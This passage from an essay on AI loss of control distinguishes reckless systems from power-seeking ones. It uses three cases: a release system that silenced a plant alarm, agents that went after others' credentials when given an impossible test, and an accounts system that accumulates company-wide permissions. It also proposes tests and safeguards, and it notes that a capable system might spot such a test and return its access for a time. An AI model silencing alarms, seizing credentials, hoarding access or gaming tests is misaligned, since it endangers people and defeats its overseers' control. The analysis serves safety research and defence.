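Multiplying these gives about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third by ten and halve the second, which gives about 0.05%. With smaller cuts they get 1.9%. The two answers differ about fortyfold only because they give different weight to the same arguments, so the figures are best read as illustrations. The July attack is a reason to keep the cut to the second probability small, since an impossible task was enough to make hundreds of agents go after other people's credentials.

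A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed out another gap. Paul Christiano's work on a similar design had treated attacks on the underlying model as a serious problem whose solutions have significant drawbacks, but the reader found no comparable discussion for language agents. Kirk-Giannini has since stressed that their central claim is about people losing control of a system, which is a separate danger from someone misusing it.

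### Three systems after the task is done

We should be able to tell a reckless system from a power-seeking one once the task is finished, or once someone supplies whatever the system was trying to get. A power-seeking system would likely try to keep what it took, while a reckless one would have no further use for it.

| | What it gained | If it is only reckless | If it is power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
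| Silenced alarm | An open gate | Leaves S-12 alone after the release | Tries to keep control of plant signals |
| Credentials for a test | Access to Hugging Face | Stops using them after a pass | Saves them for unrelated work |
| Permissions for accounts | Access across the company | Lets them lapse when it has the data | Renews them and asks for more |

The release system should fall in the reckless column. If an engineer opened the gate by hand, the system would have no reason to touch S-12. The alarm might still stay silent after a normal run, but only because the plan included no step to switch it back on. Investigators should therefore check whether the system makes new efforts to keep the signal low, not just whether the signal is low.

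It is harder to tell whether the July agents were power-seeking. Credentials are a form of power, and METR classified 66 of 100 agents as interested in credentials or shared infrastructure. But most seem to have wanted access to pass the test. They could never consider the job done, because they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist. In a replay, researchers could tell half the agents that they had passed and leave them running. If those agents dropped the credentials, the access was for the test. If they kept gathering more, or stored some for other work, that would be evidence of power-seeking. The researchers would also have to watch the board, because credentials kept there could be available to new agents after the agents that found them had gone.

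For the accounts system, the company could supply every figure in a single file at the start of the month. A system that needed access only for the accounts should then stop asking for it. If it kept asking, it might be seeking power or just following its notes. To test which, the company could offer two permissions with equally dull names, one for a retired server and one for the whole company's files, and let the system find out what each one opens. A system that follows its notes blindly would request both, while a power-seeking system would favour the one for the company's files.

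Keeping something is weak evidence of power-seeking when it takes no effort. A password can stay in a file simply because no instruction says to delete it, so the test should make keeping access take a little effort, such as filling in a weekly renewal form. The test might also miss a capable power-seeking system that recognised it and handed everything back, expecting to get more later.

### Does the difference matter to the people harmed?

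Someone injured because an alarm stayed silent is no better off if the system's only goal was a release. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give this objection a firmer basis. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They say staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The plant's operators lost the sensing part when the alarm went silent, although the system gained no additional control over the plant.

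The objection is right about how bad the harm is. A reckless system with access to enough alarms could do more damage than a power-seeking one with access to a few folders. But the distinction still affects which safeguards work. The best repair for the release system is to stop the gate from reading the alarm, which removes the system's reason to silence it. It would help to let agents facing an impossible test report that the task can't be done and to give them credit for being right.

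Neither kind of repair would help much with the accounts system. Giving it one missing file removes one reason to seek access, but its notes contain recommendations to get access for jobs that haven't come up yet. The company would need permissions that expire unless a person renews them, a limit on the total permissions the system can hold across all its sessions, and regular checks of its notes. It should also keep the system away from the process that approves permissions. Omohundro warns that a capable system will treat a barrier as a problem to solve, as the session that opened a file in every folder did.

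A wrong diagnosis in either direction can leave the real problem unfixed. If the company treats the accounts system as merely reckless, it will fix each month's problem while the system's access grows. The plant's owner, if it treats the release system as power-seeking, may focus on making permissions expire and leave the gate connected to the alarm, so the next system with legitimate write access could silence the alarm again.
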